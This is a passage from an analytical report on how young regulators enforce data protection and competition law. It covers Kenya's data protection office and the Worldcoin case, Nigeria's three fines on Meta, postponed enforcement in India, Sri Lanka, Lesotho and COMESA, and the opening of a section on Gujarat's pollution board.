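Judging by its accounts, the office appears to collect few of its fines. It announced three fines worth 9.375 million shillings in September 2023, including those on the lender and the school. It recorded no income from fines in the year to June 2024, and 754,454 shillings (about $5,800) in the following year. Even if all of this came from the September 2023 fines, the office had collected only 8 per cent of them, about the same share as India's Competition Commission. The rate could be higher if some companies paid the Treasury directly. Compensation goes to the complainants, so the accounts don't show how much of it offenders paid.

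Juma and Faturoti call fines a key source of funding for authorities like Kenya's data protection commissioner. In Kenya, however, fines came to less than 0.1 per cent of the budget. Registration fees brought in about 57 million shillings in the same year, some 75 times as much as fines.

### Staff and budget

The office is less short of money than it expected to be. In the year to June 2025 it had 860.3 million shillings (about $6.7 million), slightly more than South Africa's Regulator, and spent nearly all of it. The auditors noted that two employees made up about 2 per cent of the workforce, which implies a staff of around 100. That is ten times the number in 2021 and slightly more than the 92 posts the government first approved.

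Staff costs took 24 per cent of the Kenyan office's spending, whereas South Africa's Regulator allocates nearly three quarters of its budget to salaries. The Kenyan office spent 149 million shillings on advertising, printing and awareness campaigns, 42 million on investigations and enforcement, and 25 million on legal costs. These priorities fit an authority that set out to persuade first, but they also help explain why it has issued only twenty fines.

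The office still has problems with funding and staffing. The Treasury releases money late, and the government's grant fell from 857 million to 810 million shillings in a year. Private companies hire away data protection experts, as they do in South Africa. The office's awareness programme reached only 22 of Kenya's 47 counties because of budget constraints. Using accredited outside auditors saves the office staff time, but some companies could not afford them. This is partly why the office fell a few short of its target of 50 audits and inspections.

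### Worldcoin

Worldcoin was the office's hardest test involving a foreign technology company. The project belongs to Tools for Humanity, an American company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It scans people's irises with a metal sphere so that they can prove online that they are human, and pays them in cryptocurrency. The company registered with the office in 2023, and that July large crowds queued in Nairobi to be scanned. Registration gave the office a record of the company but did not stop it from collecting iris scans, which are among the most sensitive kinds of personal data.

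The office issued a public warning, and in August 2023 the government suspended the scanning. The office also alleged breaches of the Act and went to court, but the decisive case came from Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates over constitutional rights, and four other applicants. On 5 May 2025 the High Court ruled that the company had collected the scans unlawfully, because it had not properly assessed the risks to the people it scanned and because paying them had undermined their consent. The court ordered the company to delete the data under the office's supervision.

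The cap on fines did not limit the court's deletion order, which was a much stronger remedy than a fine would have been. Each person who signed up in 2023 received tokens worth roughly 7,000 shillings, so the maximum fine was about what the company paid to recruit 700 of the hundreds of thousands of people it scanned.

The result is weaker evidence of the office's own credibility, because a ministry stopped the scanning, campaigners won the judgment, and the ruling came 21 months after the suspension. Kenya also had unusual leverage, since Worldcoin needed devices and staff in Nairobi to scan anyone.

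When Kassait left office in November 2026, she called negotiations with multinational technology companies "lopsided" for a country that relies on their infrastructure. The legal reforms that would let the office pursue cases across borders with help from foreign authorities were still unfinished.

### The clinic's appeal

The office's most serious court defeat arose from a patient's complaint. In May 2023 a woman undressed for an ultrasound at Nutrihealth, a Nairobi clinic, and then noticed a camera pointing at the examination table. The clinic told her it was not recording. She complained to the office that December, and the office ordered the clinic to remove the camera and pay her 1.25 million shillings, nearly $10,000.

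On 12 November 2026 the High Court set aside the compensation because the office had decided the complaint without a hearing. Rijo (2026), in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*, reports that the order to remove the camera still stands and that the complaint returns to the office in January 2027. Indian tribunals have cancelled fines for similar reasons. The 90-day limit may have made the mistake more likely, since it leaves little time to hear both sides. The appeal took two and a half years, longer than any time the office saved by not holding a hearing.

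Justice W.F. Andayi also pointed out that the Act entitles people to compensation for harm but does not say who decides whether they suffered any. The office's power to order payment comes from one of the 2021 regulations, and the judge left the regulation's validity for a separate case in which the Attorney General can be heard. If a court strikes down the regulation, the office could lose a remedy it has used 184 times, and people who have already been ordered to pay might refuse.

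It is hard to tell how often the office loses in court. Its annual report for 2024/25 lists 89 "litigation matters" as addressed, but also states that no court case involved the office that year.

### Progress, or a cost of business

Juma and Faturoti conclude that Kenya has made "measurable progress" in enforcement. They found that its office issued more determinations than any other African data protection authority in 2023, though its fines that year totalled only about $124,700. There is other evidence of progress. The European Union is considering a formal finding that Kenyan law protects personal data adequately, which would let data flow to Kenya more freely, and Kassait won an international privacy award in 2026, according to Msafiri's *Kassait wins global privacy award*. Kassait says that organisations now have to account for how they use personal data, though she is describing her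 own achievement.

Most of this evidence measures what the office does. Nobody has measured whether lenders harass fewer people than in 2022, and a rise in complaints could mean either more abuse or more people who know where to complain. Without such data, it is also hard to prove the objection that companies treat fines as a cost of business, but the objection is persuasive for large companies. The maximum fine is 5 million shillings, so a company with a turnover of billions could be certain of paying it and still not change its plans.

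The objection is weaker for small organisations. A fine or award of one or two million shillings can hurt a clinic, a school or a small lender, and these have been typical targets. Many small cases may therefore have given the regulator credibility with small companies but almost none with large ones.

Compensation could have narrowed that gap, because the total grows with the number of people harmed. In November 2025 the office ordered Liquid Telecom, a large network operator, to pay one complainant 700,000 shillings, allAfrica reported. One such award is minor for a large company, but a thousand would total 700 million shillings, 140 times the maximum fine. The Nutrihealth ruling therefore threatens the office's only financial sanction that could matter to a large company.

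Parliament could fix both weaknesses by writing the power to award compensation into the Act and changing "lower" to "higher" for large companies. The office began a review of the Act in 2024/25. Its second commissioner, Lydia Chelagat Sitienei, will have to complete the review. Parliament approved the appointment in December 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026).

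## Three Nigerian fines on Meta

Kenya's law caps a fine on a large company at about $40,000. Nigerian law allows far larger sums, and by May 2025 three regulators there had announced fines on Meta totaling about $290 million. The competition and consumer regulator defended its fine before a tribunal, but has probably not received the money. The data protection authority withdrew its orders in a settlement, and a court voided the advertising regulator's fine.

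All three cases involve the same company in the same country, so most of the difference in outcome must come from the regulators, their laws and the judges they faced.

| | Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) | Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) | Advertising Regulatory Council of Nigeria (ARCON) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of 2018, penalty regulations of 2020 | Act of 2023 | Act of 2022 |
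| Age at the time of the fine | About five years | Under two years | Under three years |
| Investigation | 38 months | 17 months | Length unknown |
| Announced fine | $220 million | $32.8 million | 60 billion naira (about $37 million) |
| Lead outside counsel | Babatunde Irukera, a former head of the FCCPC | Adeola Adedipe | Unknown |
| Fate | Upheld in April 2025 except for one order; settlement talks in September 2026 | Set aside by a settlement in late 2025 | Voided in June 2026 |
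| Collected fine | Probably nothing | Disputed | Nothing |

### The WhatsApp privacy policy

The FCCPC built its case on what users could see on their phones. In 2021 WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, changed its privacy policy and asked users to accept it. The *Investigative Report of the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission* (2023), written jointly with the NDPC, says that Nigerians who did not accept got a pop-up with an "update" button and a back arrow. The pop-up appeared more and more often, and eventually the back arrow disappeared. Europeans had a different policy, although the investigators considered the Nigerian and European data protection rules similar. The FCCPC could prove both the pressure to accept and the difference in policy without inspecting Meta's servers.

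The FCCPC also gave Meta many chances to answer. In June 2021 it sent Meta its preliminary findings and asked why it should not act on them. Meta replied through its lawyers in July and October, and met the investigators in March 2022. The FCCPC then granted Meta's request for 21 days to write a fuller answer. In May 2023 it commissioned an independent market study to check Meta's arguments about competition. It asked the government's information technology agency for technical evidence. ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision*, an analysis by a free-expression campaign group, calls the agency's help substantial and recommends that regulators without their own experts do the same.

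The 38-month investigation had slow periods, including more than a year between Meta's written answer in April 2022 and the market study. Meta offered remedies in April 2024, but the FCCPC found them inadequate and issued its order in July. India's Competition Commission also fined Meta over a WhatsApp policy change, but its fine of about $25 million was roughly a ninth of Nigeria's.

Meta appealed to the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal on 22 grounds (Onyekachi, 2025, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*). It argued that users could switch to services such as TikTok or Google Meet, and that it could not meet the FCCPC's demand for separate consent for each piece of data. It also complained that the FCCPC had never let it respond to how the fine was calculated. In India, the appeal tribunal sent the Pune bid-rigging case back over a similar failing.

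The Nigerian tribunal rejected the complaint on 25 April 2025, finding that Meta had ample opportunity to be heard. According to a statement by the FCCPC (2025), the tribunal set aside only Order 7 of the decision, because it lacked sufficient legal basis. The tribunal gave Meta 60 days to pay the fine and $35,000 in investigation costs. Meta also had to return to its 2016 data-sharing policy and file a letter of compliance by 1 July.

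### Whether Meta has paid

The 60-day deadline passed at the end of June 2025. Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025) reported that two months later the FCCPC had no update on payment and Meta did not respond to questions. In September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the FCCPC.

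Neither side appears to have announced a payment. The authority publicised its victory on the day of the judgment and would very likely have publicised a $220 million payment too, so Meta has most likely paid nothing. If so, at an interest rate of 10 per cent, the 15-month delay from the deadline to the end of September 2026 would have been worth about $27.5 million to Meta, more than four fifths of the NDPC's fine.

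The FCCPC is in a stronger negotiating position than the NDPC was because it already has a tribunal's judgment, so it can ask for more than a promise of good conduct. But Meta has seen another Nigerian regulator drop a fine, or at least cut it, so it has little reason to open with a generous offer.

### Eight orders and a settlement

The NDPC opened its own investigation in September 2023, within months of the Act that created it. allAfrica's *Meta Settles With Nigerian Govt Out of Court* (2025) lists failure to file audit reports among the alleged breaches, but the main dispute was about behavioural advertising, which selects the advertisements people see by tracking what they do online. On 18 February 2025 the NDPC issued a 58-page decision with eight corrective orders and the fine.

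Meta asked the Federal High Court in Abuja to suspend the decision. Justice James Omotosho refused on 4 March, so Meta did not get the kind of stay that has held up so much money in India. It then sued to have the decision quashed, claiming the NDPC had denied it a fair hearing. The NDPC replied that Meta had broken the procedural rules for such suits. Omotosho was due to rule on that objection on 3 October, but Channels TV (2025) reported that the lawyers instead asked for a postponement because settlement talks were well advanced. The parties signed a settlement at the end of the month, and the court adopted its terms as a judgment on 3 November.

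Premium Times, in the investigation that allAfrica republished, compared the settlement with the original decision:

| Subject | NDPC's decision, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural advertising | Obtain express, specific consent immediately | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Impact assessment | Assess how Meta's algorithms affect human rights and democracy | Meet the Act's requirements |
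| Data sent abroad | Stop unless the NDPC approves | Have "safeguards" |
| Data about people who don't use Meta's services | Stop collecting it from users | No specific term |
| Privacy policy | Explain the risks of profiling, including to health | No specific term |
| Public education | Link to videos on the dangers of manipulative data processing | No specific term |
| Money | Pay $32.8 million | No fine; Meta pays the NDPC's lawyers |

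Meta promised to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its technical and organisational measures, taking the Act into account. It admitted no wrongdoing.

The difference in wording matters most if the NDPC has to prove a breach. An inspector can check whether a consent screen exists and whether the NDPC approved a transfer. To prove that Meta has not used its best endeavours, the NDPC would have to show what Meta could have done but chose not to do, which takes more technical skill than proving the original breach. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, noted in a Premium Times interview that the Act already required lawful processing, impact assessments and safeguards for transfers. Meta therefore promised little beyond what the Act already required.

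The settlement's one advantage over the Act alone is that its terms are both a contract and a court judgment, so the NDPC could go straight to a judge if Meta ignored them. But the NDPC gave up the right to bring new proceedings or issue new orders about the same matters. It says the settlement does not limit its powers, and it can still act on future breaches. However, if Meta continues a practice that the February 2025 decision condemned, its lawyers will presumably argue that the practice is already covered by the settlement.

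The NDPC had reasons to settle. It was young and faced eleven lawyers with five of its own, according to the lists in PPC Land. A defeat might have left it with no orders, no money and a precedent against its power to fine anyone, and ARCON suffered much of that seven months later. These reasons justify giving up the money better than giving up the orders. The NDPC could have dropped the fine and kept two or three orders it could check, such as the one on consent. Nothing published so far explains why it did not.

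### Two accounts of the money

Premium Times concluded from certified court papers that the fine had been written off. Olumide Babalola, a Nigerian privacy lawyer who read the same judgment, found that it stipulated no payment and that one clause released Meta from all debts and liabilities in the matter. The terms PPC Land quotes do not support its report that Meta would pay the full $32.8 million.

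The NDPC's spokesman, Itunu Dosekun, gave a different account, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. Dosekun said that Meta had paid the government an undisclosed part of the money and that joint projects had replaced the rest. These included awareness campaigns on Facebook in January and February 2026 and a translation of the Act into local languages. In June the NDPC launched a two-year programme with Meta's support, which includes research, training for data protection officers and campaigns for vulnerable groups, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026).

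Both accounts could be true if there is a second agreement. The court papers end Meta's claims "except as the parties have otherwise agreed", which leaves room for one, and Babalola raised the possibility of an undisclosed arrangement. Until the NDPC publishes a figure or a receipt, the account based on the court papers is better supported. The Data Privacy Lawyers Association of Nigeria has threatened to sue, arguing that the NDPC had no authority to bargain the fine away.

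The joint projects may do some good, particularly the translation. They also make the NDPC partly dependent on a company it supervises, and they don't show whether Meta treats Nigerians' data differently. Ndatse saw no strong evidence that it does. Tracy Keshi, the campaigner who warned that the settlement set a precedent, told Premium Times that real change is difficult to assess without third-party audits or disclosures by the NDPC.

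### Who may impose a fine

ARCON regulates advertising and requires companies to have advertisements vetted before publication. On 18 June 2026 Justice Yellim Bogoro of the Federal High Court in Lagos voided ARCON's 60 billion naira fine on Facebook Nigeria Operations Limited. According to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*, Bogoro ruled that the regulator had exceeded its statutory powers and denied the company a fair hearing.

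Lawyers could have predicted the result, because more than a year earlier another judge had held, in a case brought by the betting company Betway, that only a court or the Advertising Offences Tribunal could impose punitive fines for advertising offences. The Court of Appeal had reasoned similarly about the oil spill agency that fined ExxonMobil. ThisDay's *ARCON vs. Facebook* (2026) reports that ARCON seemed to learn from the Betway ruling. In two later cases, against a power company and a hotel, the agency relied more on getting advertisements regularised and referring offenders to the tribunal.

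ARCON had once taken a safer route against Meta as well. In 2022 it sued Meta and the company that represented Meta's advertising business in Nigeria over unvetted advertisements, a claim the law firm Templars puts at 30 billion naira. ThisDay reports that ARCON dropped the suit in July 2024. ARCON later fined the local Facebook company on its own authority, but Bogoro found too little evidence that this company acted as Meta's agent. By dropping the first suit, ARCON had given up both a court that could order payment and the defendant that ran the platform.

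Raheem Akingbolu of ThisDay thinks the finding about the local company matters more than the lost fine, because a platform could use it to keep its Nigerian office out of reach of Nigerian law. That may be too pessimistic, since Bogoro ruled on the evidence ARCON had produced, and a regulator can avoid the problem by naming the parent company, as the FCCPC and the NDPC both did. But the regulator would then have to collect the fine from a company based in California.

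ARCON did not have the whole government behind it either. A month later, a presidential aide publicly defended the judgment and drew criticism for it, according to allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026).

The FCCPC has a firmer legal basis. Its Act empowers it to apply sanctions, 2020 regulations govern its penalties, and companies can appeal to a specialist tribunal. That tribunal held that the FCCPC had acted within the constitution, though a higher court might disagree. The FCCPC told the tribunal that it meant the $220 million to remedy discrimination, not to punish Meta financially, and the NDPC called its own fine a "remedial fee". Those labels could matter if a higher court has to decide whether only judges may punish. The settlement ended the NDPC's case before any court had tested its power to fine Meta.

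### The threat to leave

Aimuengheuwa (2025) reported that Meta responded to the tribunal's judgment by threatening to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria over the fines and over data rules that it considered unworkable. The FCCPC replied on 3 May in *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (2025) that the threat was "a calculated move" to turn the public against its decision. It added that Meta had faced larger penalties in Texas and the European Union without threatening to leave.

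That comparison also shows Nigeria's difficulty, because Meta earns far more in Europe and Texas and would lose more by leaving them. Unlike MTN, Meta has no licence or masts to lose in Nigeria, and its main asset there is its audience. DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations* (2024) reported that more than 50 million Nigerians use WhatsApp. These users give the regulator leverage as long as Meta wants to keep them, but once Meta talks of leaving, they become a source of pressure on the regulator, since they may blame the government if they lose their messaging service.

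Some of the pressure was on Meta. ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria's users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), a joint statement with African digital rights groups, urged the company to obey the tribunal and called a withdrawal a direct attack on freedom of expression. Meta did not leave. Its services were still running two months after the payment deadline, and it was still negotiating more than a year later. So far it has not had to choose between paying and leaving, because Nigeria has not visibly tried to force it to pay.

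Nigeria could also threaten Meta with a ban. The government banned Twitter in June 2021 and later claimed to have reached a deal with the company, but the terms have stayed secret. Techpoint Africa suggested that the FCCPC might press the government to suspend Meta's services too. A ban would hurt the same users as a withdrawal by Meta, so neither side can carry out its strongest threat without harming people whose support it wants. That makes a negotiated settlement likely, whatever the merits of the case.

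The threat's effect is unclear. The NDPC settled less than six months after Meta made it, and Dosekun explained that the NDPC wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". This suggests the NDPC was worried about investment, but it also risked losing a lawsuit. The FCCPC held its position in public and was in talks 16 months later, as many litigants are after a first judgment.

Meta probably cared more about the orders than about the money. PPC Land puts Meta's advertising revenue at about $50 billion in one quarter of 2025, so $220 million is less than half a day's worth. Having to get separate consent for every use of data would cost Meta more if the requirement spread, and other African regulators could demand the same once Nigeria had it. The NDPC's settlement fits this reading, since Meta got rid of the specific orders as well as the fine.

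### Private lawsuits

Seven weeks after the court adopted the NDPC's settlement, a Nigerian rights organisation and five individuals prepared their own suit, with Babalola as one of their lawyers. They won on 25 September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* that Justice A.F. Pokanu of the High Court of Lagos State found that Meta had violated the applicants' constitutional right to privacy by profiling them for advertising without a lawful basis.

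Meta had argued that its terms of service made the profiling part of its contract with users. The court in Pokanu rejected this argument, which answered a question the settlement had left open. The NDPC had originally demanded consent, but the settlement let Meta rely on any "appropriate" basis, and Meta chose contract. The court took 254 days from filing to judgment, about half as long as the NDPC's investigation.

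The court's remedy was small compared with its finding. The applicants had asked for $200 million and received $100,000, or about $17,000 each if they share it equally. About 2,000 users would have to win $17,000 each for Meta to pay as much as the NDPC fined it. Pokanu ordered Meta to stop processing the applicants' data unlawfully, which protects six of more than 60 million people. The judge also ordered Meta to bring its Nigerian operations into line with the Act and to file a sworn statement of compliance within eight weeks, by 20 November. That order applies more widely, but the court has no inspectors to check Meta's statement. Meta can also appeal.

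At about the same time, a court in Delta State dismissed a $25 million privacy suit against Meta. *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta* (Agbo, 2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Meta had violated the applicant's rights or processed her data unlawfully. The Lagos applicants seem to have had an easier task, because Meta defended its profiling as a contractual necessity, which left the judge a mainly legal question. If a company denies the facts, an individual has no power to search its offices or demand its records.

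Private suits can therefore settle what the law means, and in Lagos one did so faster than any of the three regulators. They are much less useful for finding out what a company does with its data, or for changing its conduct towards everyone else. Babalola had warned that the settlement would limit victims' chances of redress. The Lagos victory shows it did not remove them, but an applicant like the one in Delta could have cited the NDPC's 58 pages of findings if the NDPC had kept them in force and given up only the fine.

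## Laws whose enforcement was postponed

Nigeria's regulators fined Meta within a few years of receiving their powers. Other governments have passed laws that no one could enforce until years later. Such a delay should help a regulator avoid some of the mistakes that led India's Competition Commission to lose so many of its fines, but only if it uses the time to hire staff, publish guidance and test its systems. In most of the following cases, hardly anyone used the time.

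### India's empty Board

India's Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. A month later a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the government would finish the rules and appoint the Data Protection Board within 30 days, according to IAPP's *India DPDPA rules, Data Protection Board appointees imminent* (2023). Companies would probably get a year's grace, but breaches in the meantime would "get accumulated" for the Board to deal with later.

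The rules took another 26 months. In December 2024 the government told the upper house of Parliament that it would choose the Board's members only after issuing the rules (Rajya Sabha, 2024). It therefore did two slow jobs one after the other, although it could have looked for candidates while drafting the rules.

When the rules came out in November 2025, the ministry also fixed the order in which the Act would start. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2025) sets three dates:

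| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | The Board's legal existence, and the provisions on its members and staff |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to investigate them |
| 13 May 2027 | Companies' duties, individuals' rights, and the Board's remaining powers, including fines |

A consent manager is a company through which people can give, review and withdraw permission for the use of their data. The order is sensible on paper, because the Board would have a year to hire people and then six months to practise on a small group of companies before supervising everyone else. The schedule also broke Chandrasekhar's promise about accumulated breaches, because companies cannot breach duties that have not yet taken effect.

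The Board will be able to impose large fines. The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) gives maximum fines of 250 crore rupees (about $28 million) for failing to keep personal data reasonably secure, 200 crore for hiding a data breach or breaking the rules on children's data, and 50 crore for most other violations. Appeals will go to TDSAT, the tribunal that also hears telecom disputes.

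The Board is to have a chairperson and four members serving two-year terms, according to DPDP Wiki, an online guide to the Act. In December 2025 the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said that the software for the Board's online office was ready and that work on the appointment procedure had begun (Daily Excelsior, *Groundwork started for data protection board; online office software ready*). The ministry invited applications on 6 May 2026, almost six months after the Board was legally established. On 14 November it had still not settled the appointments, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

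*India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Indian companies worth at least 2 crore rupees can now apply through a new portal, and that the Board decides who qualifies. Nobody can make those decisions yet, so the six months meant for practice have begun with no one in place to practise.

In a case before the Madhya Pradesh High Court, Parth Sharma objected to Instagram's plan to drop end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to everyone except the sender and the receiver. The government's lawyer replied that Sharma should have gone first to India's Data Protection Board. The judges agreed and gave the Board fifteen days to hold a hearing and issue a reasoned decision. But the Board had no members, as Chaudhary (2026) points out in *India's Data Protection Board*. Even a fully staffed Board could not lawfully have heard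 the complaint, because the sections on inquiries and procedure do not take effect until May 2027.

In January 2026 the ministry proposed cutting the 18 months companies had to prepare to 12, according to Storyboard18, an Indian business news site. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, reports that the ministry also wanted some rules to apply immediately, including the one on official requests for information from companies. In November 2026 the main duties were still due to start the following May. Under the 12-month plan, they would have started in November 2026 with nobody to enforce them.

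### Sri Lanka and Lesotho

Sri Lanka has created its regulator before companies' duties begin. Its Personal Data Protection Act of 2022 gave the government up to three years to start the main duties, and the government chose 18 March 2025, at the end of that period. Shortly beforehand, it withdrew the date while it prepared amendments.

In July 2026 the government set a new date of 1 January 2027, more than 21 months after the old one. Daily FT's *Data protection compliance regime takes effect on 1 Jan. 2027* (2026) lists the rules on lawful processing as starting then, along with companies' duties to appoint data protection officers, report breaches, assess risks and control transfers abroad. The Data Protection Authority has told companies to use the remaining months to review their contracts and safeguards. The article does not list the parts on individuals' rights and on penalties. If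 the part on penalties starts later, the authority will for a while be unable to punish companies that neglect their duties, much as in South Africa until July 2021. Daily Mirror's *Legal experts flag unique compliance landscape in staggered PDPA rollout* reports that lawyers called the staggered arrangement unique.

The postponement rewarded companies that had not prepared. Suppose compliance costs a company 10 million rupees and it can earn 12 per cent a year on its money. If it guessed in March 2025 that the deadline would be postponed and did nothing until January 2027, it saved about 1.8 million in present value. A competitor that prepared for the original deadline paid the full amount on time. Companies that remember this will probably be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

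Lesotho has waited longest. Its Data Protection Act dates from 2011, but the country still had no data protection commission in March 2026, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026). Cenfri, a South African research organisation, expects some lag wherever a country adopts one broad data protection law, because the country has to build a new institution before it can enforce the law, but fifteen years is far too long to explain that way.

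### COMESA's late start

COMESA, the trade bloc of eastern and southern Africa, adopted competition rules in 2004, but the COMESA Competition Commission, based in Malawi, did not start to enforce them until 14 January 2013. *The COMESA Competition Commission (CCC), Earlier Experiences and Lessons* (Kigwiru and Mwemba, 2021) quotes the Commission's first chief executive, George Lipimile, on the delay. He said it was hard to persuade member states to pay for a regional competition authority because the idea was new. He thought a lack of money might have been the main cause of the delay, and mentioned a shortage of skilled staff as another possible factor.

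The nine-year wait did not settle the main legal question of whether the regional rules applied in a country that had not written them into its own law. The commission announced that companies should notify it alone of any planned merger affecting two or more member states. Kenya's competition authority disagreed and required local firms to file with it as well, so a single merger could need two approvals. The commission had also set its threshold at zero, so even tiny cross-border mergers needed a filing. Businesses and their lawyers objected to the fees, which were high for small firms.

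The commission chose to bargain rather than ask the bloc's ministers to amend the rules and give it exclusive authority over such mergers. It signed cooperation agreements with ten national authorities, including Kenya's, and held workshops in almost every member state. It arranged for officials from countries with new or planned authorities to visit established ones. It also cut its fees.

National authorities also lost filing fees whenever a merger went to the regional body. The commission therefore keeps half of each fee and divides the rest among the countries concerned, in proportion to the companies' turnover in each. If the fee is 100 and the companies earn 60 per cent of their regional turnover in Kenya and 40 per cent in Zambia, the commission keeps 50, Kenya gets 30 and Zambia gets 20.

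Kenya gave way in 2019 and changed its rules. A company whose merger meets the regional thresholds now only has to tell the Kenyan authority, within 14 days, that it has filed with the commission. Kigwiru and Mwemba credit the commission's voluntary approach, though Mwemba worked there and had reason to see it favourably. Kenya's change of rules is stronger evidence for the approach, but their account doesn't separate the effect of the workshops from that of the money.

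Merger review suited a commission that started late and had few staff, because the companies bring their own cases and pay for them. The commission's experience with mergers is weaker evidence of whether it could have won over hostile governments while investigating a cartel of their largest companies.

### What the waiting built

| Body | Law | Start of enforcement | Evidence of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
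| India's Data Protection Board | 2023 | May 2027 (planned) | Rules, software, a portal and workshops; no members |
| Sri Lanka's Data Protection Authority | 2022 | Companies' duties start January 2027 | A working authority that advises companies; an amended Act |
| Lesotho's commission | 2011 | No date | None |
| COMESA Competition Commission | 2004 | January 2013 | Little, for lack of money and staff |

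India's government has used some of the time well. It collected 6,915 comments on the draft rules, and in October 2026 it issued an order clarifying the rules on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities (India Briefing, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, 2026). It scheduled workshops in Hyderabad and Kolkata for that November (Digital India, 2026). If companies and their lawyers find an ambiguity before the duties start, the ministry can fix it with an order before anyone loses a case over it.

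But most of this prepares companies rather than the Board. The Press Information Bureau says the 18 months are for organisations to adjust their systems, and in January the ministry asked the large platforms how quickly they could be ready. The deadline applies whether or not the Board is ready.

Budgets are among the best evidence of whether a regulator is hiring, because hiring takes money. India's government gave the Board 5 crore rupees for 2025–26 and later cut that to 2 crore, according to PAI's *DPDP Rules 2025 + Data Protection Board* (2025). The next budget raised it to 10 crore (NewsX, *Union Budget 2026*, 2026), or roughly $1.1 million. That is less than a sixth of what India's Competition Commission spends in a year and about a sixth of the budget of Kenya's data protection office. One maximum fine would equal 25 years of the Board's funding at that level.

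The Board's workload is likely to be enormous. South African organisations reported 2,374 data breaches in 2024/25. India has more than twenty times as many people, so the same rate per person would mean about 50,000 reports a year. Indian companies may report less diligently at first, but even 5,000 reports a year would be a lot for five people and whatever staff they can hire.

A regulator's budget and headcount can be misleading signs of its readiness, because trained staff may leave before enforcement begins, as they did at India's Competition Commission. It would be better to count the trained staff still in post on the day enforcement starts, and to check whether they have already taken a mock complaint from investigation through a hearing to a signed decision. A mock case costs almost nothing and would probably expose gaps in the authority's procedure before a court did.

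### Fixed dates and capacity conditions

A legislature can postpone enforcement until a fixed date or until the regulator is ready. India and Sri Lanka use dates. The main advantage of a fixed date is that companies know when to spend money on compliance. An approaching deadline also gives the government some reason to make appointments to the regulator.

Postponing enforcement to a fixed date can work well, as the European Union's data protection regulation shows. Its duties became enforceable in May 2018, and Chaudhary notes that in most member states the national authorities had already been operating for years. The United Kingdom's was more than three decades old. A fixed date is much riskier for a country that has to create its regulator in the same period. If the regulator has no staff by that date, nobody enforces the duties, and companies learn from the start that they can ignore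 the law.

Enforcement dates can also change. India set its dates in a government notice, which the ministry can replace with another notice. Sri Lanka set its original limit in the Act itself, but the new date falls well past that limit, so even a deadline in a statute can be postponed.

Under a capacity condition, a regulator could start to fine companies only once it had, for example, all its members, forty investigators and published rules of procedure. This would prevent an unstaffed regulator from taking on 50,000 breach reports. But it would also let whoever controls the appointments block the law by leaving a seat vacant, which a government that dislikes the law would find easier than asking Parliament to repeal it. None of the four laws had a formal capacity condition, though in practice COMESA's rules were delayed until there was money and staff, and Lesotho's Act is still delayed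 for lack of a commission.

Conditions would also give companies grounds to challenge fines in court. A company facing a large fine would check whether the regulator had the required forty investigators when it opened the case, and whether trainees count. Indian companies have had fines overturned for lesser reasons. A government in a hurry could meet a condition on paper by transferring forty clerks from another department, which is the sort of imitation that Pritchett and colleagues warned about.

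The two approaches have opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Companies' duties could start on a fixed date, since that needs no regulator, while large fines wait until the regulator meets a few easily verified conditions, such as having all its members and publishing its procedures. If the regulator was late, another body would have to cover the gap. Chaudhary suggests that judges who send people to India's Board should let them return to the High Court at once if the Board fails to act in time. Cenfri would rely more on existing regulators, particularly in finance, which often have experience with customers' data. That would help bank customers in Lesotho but do little for someone with a complaint about Instagram, which has no sector regulator in most countries.

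The conditions would also need a time limit, after which the fining power starts anyway or passes to another body. Without one, a government could postpone fines indefinitely by leaving a single seat empty.

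## Experiments with a pollution regulator in Gujarat

These histories cannot show what would have happened if a government had given its regulator the same powers in a different order, because no country tried both orders. A randomised trial gets closer to an answer. Chance decides which companies come under a new rule and which stay under the old one, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the rule. Regulators rarely agree to such trials, but the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the environmental regulator of an industrial state in western India, has agreed to several.

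Indian states set up their pollution boards under a 1974 law, but Gujarat's board has the same gap between formal powers and capacity as the younger digital authorities. It can close a factory or have its electricity cut off, but it has few qualified inspectors for about 20,000 plants.

### Who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that inspections were failing and ordered the most polluting kinds of plant to submit a third-party audit every year. The plant chooses and pays an outside firm, whose team visits for a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends its readings to the board.

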